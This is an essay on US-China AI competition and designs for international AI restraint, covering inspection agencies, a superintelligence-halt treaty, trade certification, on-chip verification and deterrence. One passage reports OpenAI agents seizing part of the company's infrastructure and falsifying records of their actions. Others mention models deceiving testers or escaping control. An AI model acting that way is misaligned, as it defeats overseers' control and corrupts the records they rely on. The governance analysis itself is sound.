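Some critics of the AI race argue that the structure of world politics doesn't force anyone into it. They say the United States and China are racing because their leaders have decided that AI is a contest, and that those leaders could decide otherwise. Versions of this view include Babic and Wong's argument that AI is a stag hunt and Wendt's older claim that anarchy is what states make of it.

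The events of 2025 and 2026 give this argument some support. Trump's belief that the winner takes everything and Kratsios's scepticism about catastrophic risk are both judgements about the technology. Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, judges the danger very differently. A president who shared his view could prefer a mutual slowdown even if China were as strong as before.

But a government can choose only its own policy. An American president who wanted to slow down would still have to consider what China would do, and could not be sure without inspections, which China has not offered. Chip policy also supports the structural argument, because two presidents who disagreed about most things both tried to hold China back. Leaders seem to have a good deal of choice about summits, panels and hotlines, but there is much less evidence that they have it in decisions that affect which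 country is ahead.

### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has published the view that only a crisis will end the deadlock. In VOA's report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue until a "catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

Past crises produced agreements quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and banned most nuclear tests soon afterwards. The Soviet government was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and by September states had negotiated a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 seem to have had a similar but milder effect. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for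 AI incidents about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, although they would probably have met anyway.

These agreements provided for warning, communication or a limited ban, but none created an authority that could overrule a great power. Hiroshima was a much greater shock, and it produced only a proposal for one. A crisis can also push states apart. The Covid pandemic led most members of the World Health Organization to adopt a new agreement, but Trump cited the organisation's handling of the pandemic as one of his reasons for withdrawing the United States. If AI agents broke into Chinese or American infrastructure, each government might suspect a deliberate attack, a danger that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November.

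The word "only" is also too strong for modest agreements, because governments agreed to draft rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for a catastrophe. The historical record suggests that even a crisis may not be enough to produce a binding authority. A crisis shortens the time available for negotiation, so it helps to have a text ready. The Chernobyl convention took only five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before.

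## Designs for an AI authority, tested against the interests of powerful states

Several groups of researchers have written plans that governments could adopt after a crisis. They range from a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI research everywhere to a system of mutual threats with no treaty. A realist would ask why the United States and China would consent to each plan, who would control it, and what would happen if either country broke the rules. Most of the plans borrow from nuclear arms control, so the answers depend partly on how AI differs from nuclear technology.

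### How AI differs from nuclear technology

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Governments have to restrain firms that profit from speed |
| Scarce input | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips, which few factories can make | Inspectors can count new chips at the source |
| Hidden progress | A better design still needs scarce material | Better software gets more from the same chips | Limits on chips weaken every year |
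| Giving it up | Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a warhead | A developer can keep a secret copy | Nobody can prove that they have deleted a model |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Uses throughout the economy | Limits cost more, and the cost grows |
| Who gets hurt | The target, and the attacker if the target retaliates | Possibly the developer too | A leader may want limits for its own safety |

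The scarcity of chips helps an authority most. Barnett notes that only a handful of companies supply the printing machines and fast memory that chip factories need, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially those smuggled without records. Finished models are even harder to track, because the leading open models take up only about a terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

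Barnett expects private AI companies to lobby against restraint, because their leaders believe in the technology and expect to profit from it. But the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also favours a coordinated slowdown. A company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone and still oppose one that slows only itself. Private ownership does little to reassure foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

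Limits on AI are expensive because of its civilian value, but how expensive depends on what the limits cover. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a pause in developing new ones would cost the economy little. Barnett expects the losses to grow as people and armies come to depend on AI and investors build data centres in anticipation of further progress.

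### When restraint would be self-interested

The last row of the table matters most for realism. Trager (2026), who studies AI governance at Oxford, writes that before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. A much more capable system that escaped control could harm the country that built it as badly as any other.

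A government that expected this would have a selfish reason to stop, even if it were ahead, and less reason to worry about relative gains. Restraint would then require only confidence that the rival had stopped too, not concern for humanity or an authority above states.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of devices built into chips, calculate how likely a catastrophe must seem for states to keep an agreement. They suppose that winning the AI race is worth about 1.5 times as much to a state as keeping the present balance of power, and that the first state to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning. Under these assumptions, a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

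The same arithmetic shows why disagreement about the danger is so damaging. In this example, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. A government that breaks the agreement has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, it values breaking the agreement at 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 0.9, and keeps it. If it puts the chance at 2%, it values breaking the agreement at about 1.1, and cheats. Both governments therefore need to fear catastrophe, because one that knows its rival is unafraid has to expect cheating and may decide to race as well.

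Governments cannot easily settle this disagreement by sharing evidence, because the leading developer sees the alarming behaviour first. Aarne and Petrie point out that rivals may think its warnings are a trick to slow them down. They suggest using tamper-resistant chips to prove what happened during a test. This could show that a model had tried to deceive its testers, but experts would still argue about whether a later model would do something worse.

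Fear of AI can also lead governments to race to build it. If a government expects the developer to keep control of the AI, then the more powerful it thinks AI will be, the more reason it has to build it first. Warnings about AI's power therefore encourage restraint only among leaders who also doubt that anyone could control it.

### An inspection agency on the atomic model

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects and test them against safety standards. Governments or companies would declare their large data centres. Inspectors would compare the chips they found there with manufacturers' and sellers' records, and could ask for access at short notice if something looked wrong. Continuations argues that counting chips would be easier than counting nuclear material, because advanced chips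 pass through few companies.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because manufacturers can number each chip, whereas some plutonium always sticks to a plant's pipes. But even a small missing share could be dangerous. If the world had 10 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the other 100,000 could be enough to train a frontier model. Inspectors would also have to learn what the declared chips were being used for, which would mean looking at work that companies and armies want to keep secret.

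The great powers accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because it exempted their weapons. An AI agency with the same exemption would be easy to create but nearly useless, because the United States and China run the projects that most need inspection. It would mainly keep other countries from catching up. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better model because it exempts no member state, but its most powerful members joined when they no longer valued chemical weapons.

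If the AI agency followed the International Atomic Energy Agency's procedures, its board would report a serious breach to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. The agency would therefore be useful mainly for warning one of them of a breach by the other, early enough for it to resume its own work.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants a much stricter arrangement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to control such AI, which could take decades.

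The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. People could still use existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

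A group of chips just within that limit, running at half its top speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better software cuts the computing power that a model needs by two-thirds each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in just over five months. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this ban partly by interviewing researchers, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

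An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system, and each country would have a veto. Together they could amend the treaty for every member, and countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues are open about this inequality, writing that power over the agreement should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". The capture claim predicts this arrangement, and neither country would probably sign without a veto.

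The veto also weakens inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can be stopped only by a three-quarters vote. In their version both Council members have to approve an inspection, so China and the United States could each refuse one on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Each power would therefore rely heavily on its own spies and satellites, as in the Cold War.

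Getting states to consent is the larger problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to act once those leaders understand the danger. As evidence of concern, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But the other 62% put the chance lower, though they presumably understood the technology better than most heads of government. Understanding the technology may therefore not be enough to make leaders agree to a halt, although many researchers may have changed their minds since the survey.

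The Council could respond to a breach by demanding closer monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions, but each power could veto a decision against itself. The draft therefore lets members act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage, seize or bomb their chips as a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the computer virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. If a nuclear power had already broken its main promise, other members could hardly rely on it to keep its promise not to retaliate.

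A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large groups of chips or hand them over. Great powers signed earlier arms control treaties knowing that they could leave within months and keep whatever they had. This exit condition would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make states less willing to sign.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, another non-profit, wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040. A fixed date would reassure a leading state that it was not giving up the technology forever, but both rivals would also know when to be ready to race again.

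### Certifying countries through trade

Trager, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, sees little hope for a binding treaty on the pace of AI and proposes a body that sets standards instead. Its members would agree on safety rules and write them into their own laws. The rules might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside testing, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify countries that met the standards and list those that did not, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

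His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The leaders of the G7 countries founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, but does not send inspectors into banks. Banks avoid countries on its blacklist because a mistake could lead to huge fines or the loss of access to dollars. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

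Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already explained how such a system could spread. A country might have to restrict its trade with uncertified countries to keep its certificate. Each new member would then put pressure on its trading partners to join, much as in Gruber's account of why Mexico sought a trade deal with the United States.

This is the easiest of the formal institutions for a great power to accept. It needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, and both the United States and China already belong to the money-laundering task force. Trager thinks that governments could set up the AI body within months and that both powers would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, urge the United States to take part in international rule-making because whoever sets the standards gives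 its own companies an advantage. That advantage might persuade both powers to join, but they would then fight over the rules, and each might set up its own body to certify its friends.

The task force's record with powerful states is less encouraging than its growth. Since 2022 its blacklist has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but over the next two years it did not grant Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. In 2016 it criticised the United States for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law against this four years later, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The task force seems to have had some influence on the United States, but could not make the change last.

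Much of the task force's power comes from the dollar, so its penalties suit the United States. For AI, Trager's equivalent source of power is the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, Germany its optics, South Korea its memory, and Japan and Taiwan their materials. These suppliers could hurt either great power, but most depend on American protection and would find it very hard to refuse the United States.

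The United States already uses much of this leverage against China to stay ahead. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes a coalition, including Japan and South Korea, that the State Department launched in December 2025 to compete with China over AI supply chains. China has less reason to fear losing chips that it already cannot buy. It might adopt safety rules to regain access, but the United States would then have to lift restrictions that protect its own lead.

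The body could also check laws much more easily than conduct. Trager points out that anyone can read American law to see whether companies must report accidents. But a government could pass every required law and exempt its own secret laboratory. He proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power. This would help expose violations by private companies but reveal less about a military project with its own data centre.

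Countries without frontier AI could start setting rules for it without the United States or China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union and others make access to their markets depend on safety tests and independent audits, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This would put pressure on companies that want customers in those markets, and it would not need American or Chinese consent. But the rules would not cover models that a developer kept for itself or for its own government. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies.

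### Guarantees built into AI chips

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can do without trust if a pact gives them shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Someone or something would still have to enforce the pact, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI chips could do so. They describe a small extra processor, sealed inside each chip, that could prove what the chip had computed without revealing the data. A stricter version would block forbidden work, such as training runs above an agreed size.

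Each side would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The rivals could design the device together, or each could supply its own processor. Both processors would check every operation, and the chip would lock itself if their results differed.

They would also need to check production. If testers examine one finished device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if there are 1,000, and a 95% chance if there are 3,000. That offers fair protection against a secret training project, which would need many chips. But stealing a finished model might take only one sabotaged device, and the testers would miss it 99.9% of the time.

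These devices could make it easier for states to consent to inspection, because they could confirm that a military data centre was following the rules without admitting a foreign inspector. Aarne and Petrie would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states to change the rules in the chips. This would give a country that had fallen behind in AI a lasting say over how others used it, which would appeal to China but be a significant concession for the United States.

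The devices come closest to answering the coercion claim, because a chip that blocks forbidden work enforces a rule without a war. But Aarne and Petrie conclude that devices that only report are probably more stable, because if one side openly stops complying, the other can respond at once. With locked chips, a state that had secretly learned to break the locks could race ahead while its rival was still bound by the old rules, and could refuse to sign any change that would free the rival.

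A state that makes its own chips could also leave gradually by producing some without the device. No country yet has the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so this would take time. But the device is still a proposal, and millions of chips without it are already in use.

### Slowing down without a treaty

A leading state could restrain itself without waiting for its rival. The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about slowing down without stopping. It puts China six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods.

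If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This argument is weaker the more Chinese companies innovate for themselves. It does not apply to a complete stop, because Chinese companies would then have time to catch up even without new American progress to copy.

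Slowing down needs only American consent and leaves control with the American government, which could therefore reverse the decision at any time. China would have no obligation to slow down, and if Chinese developers lost control of a model, the American lead would offer little protection.

Patell and Guest discuss another kind of restraint, in which the United States would promise never to use AI to threaten a rival's survival but could keep developing it. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking such a promise if the United States seemed to gain. The United States could instead give up the option of attack, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. This would not depend on who was president, but it would be harder to arrange and require a much larger sacrifice.

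A selfish state might still make the sacrifice. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make war less likely, even though this made it less able to win one. If rivals might attack to stop an American breakthrough in AI, reassuring them protects Americans too.

### Deterrence without an authority

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think rivals can restrain each other without any institution. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The three expect this threat to deter every country from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction",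 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a description of what may soon exist, not as a call to attack.

This design fits realism best. No state has to consent to it, there is no central body to capture, and the states that would inflict the punishment already have the means to do so. If it worked, threats short of a major war could make a great power abandon a project. That would count against the spirit of the coercion claim, although the coercion would come from a rival rather than an institution.

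The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a state would have to act before any harm occurs, based on what its spies report about a rival's software. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would notice. Suppose the two countries together start 20 very large training runs a year, and each harmless run has a 5% chance of looking like a bid for dominance. There would be about one false alarm a year, and each could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

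*Against racing to AGI* raises the further objection that if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. A government that feared sabotage would have strong reason to invest in such protection. It could also bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make them harder for inspectors to find if the rivals later wanted a treaty.

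Whether states would carry out these threats depends on how much they fear a rival's success. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Some doubt that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, because that state would have to become almost immune to nuclear retaliation. Leaders who share that doubt would have less to fear from losing the race and little reason to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, so their threats would not deter much.

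Threats would be safer if the rivals agreed in advance on what would trigger them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty ultimately relies on much the same threats, but it adds a numerical limit, inspections and time for explanations. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe such switches as a "less explosive" form of the same deterrence. A switch would be much less dangerous than a missile, but a government might use it in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a country that ran its hospitals and power grid on AI could hardly accept that risk.

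### How the chance for restraint could pass

Most of these plans assume that governments can wait until they are frightened enough to agree. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make restraint impossible before then, and lists 15 developments that would make it harder. Barnett helped write the institute's draft treaty and so has a stake in the paper's conclusions, but the mechanisms it describes are mostly easy to check.

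Barnett considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Two concern software, since people cannot unlearn a more efficient way to train AI or an entirely new method. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can survive and copy itself without human help. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI. States that expected a ban might add to the number of untracked chips by stockpiling them before it took effect.

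Barnett classes only four as reversible: ways to defeat the monitoring of chips, the political influence of AI companies, governments' refusal of inspection, and their unwillingness to enforce the rules. The last two are central to the realist objection. A frightening accident or a new leader might remove them within months, but the technical means of control could be gone by then. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so governments might pass it without noticing.

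Barnett therefore recommends steps that governments could take before they agree on any limits. They could locate existing chips, develop ways to monitor them, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. Most of these steps need little international consent, and none would stop AI development.

Barnett recommends keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places and letting the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspection later. This could work against the other recommendations. China would probably see it as a way to preserve the American lead, and it has already responded to American export controls by investing heavily in its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, inspectors will have more factories to watch, and the United States will have less to offer China in return for letting them in.
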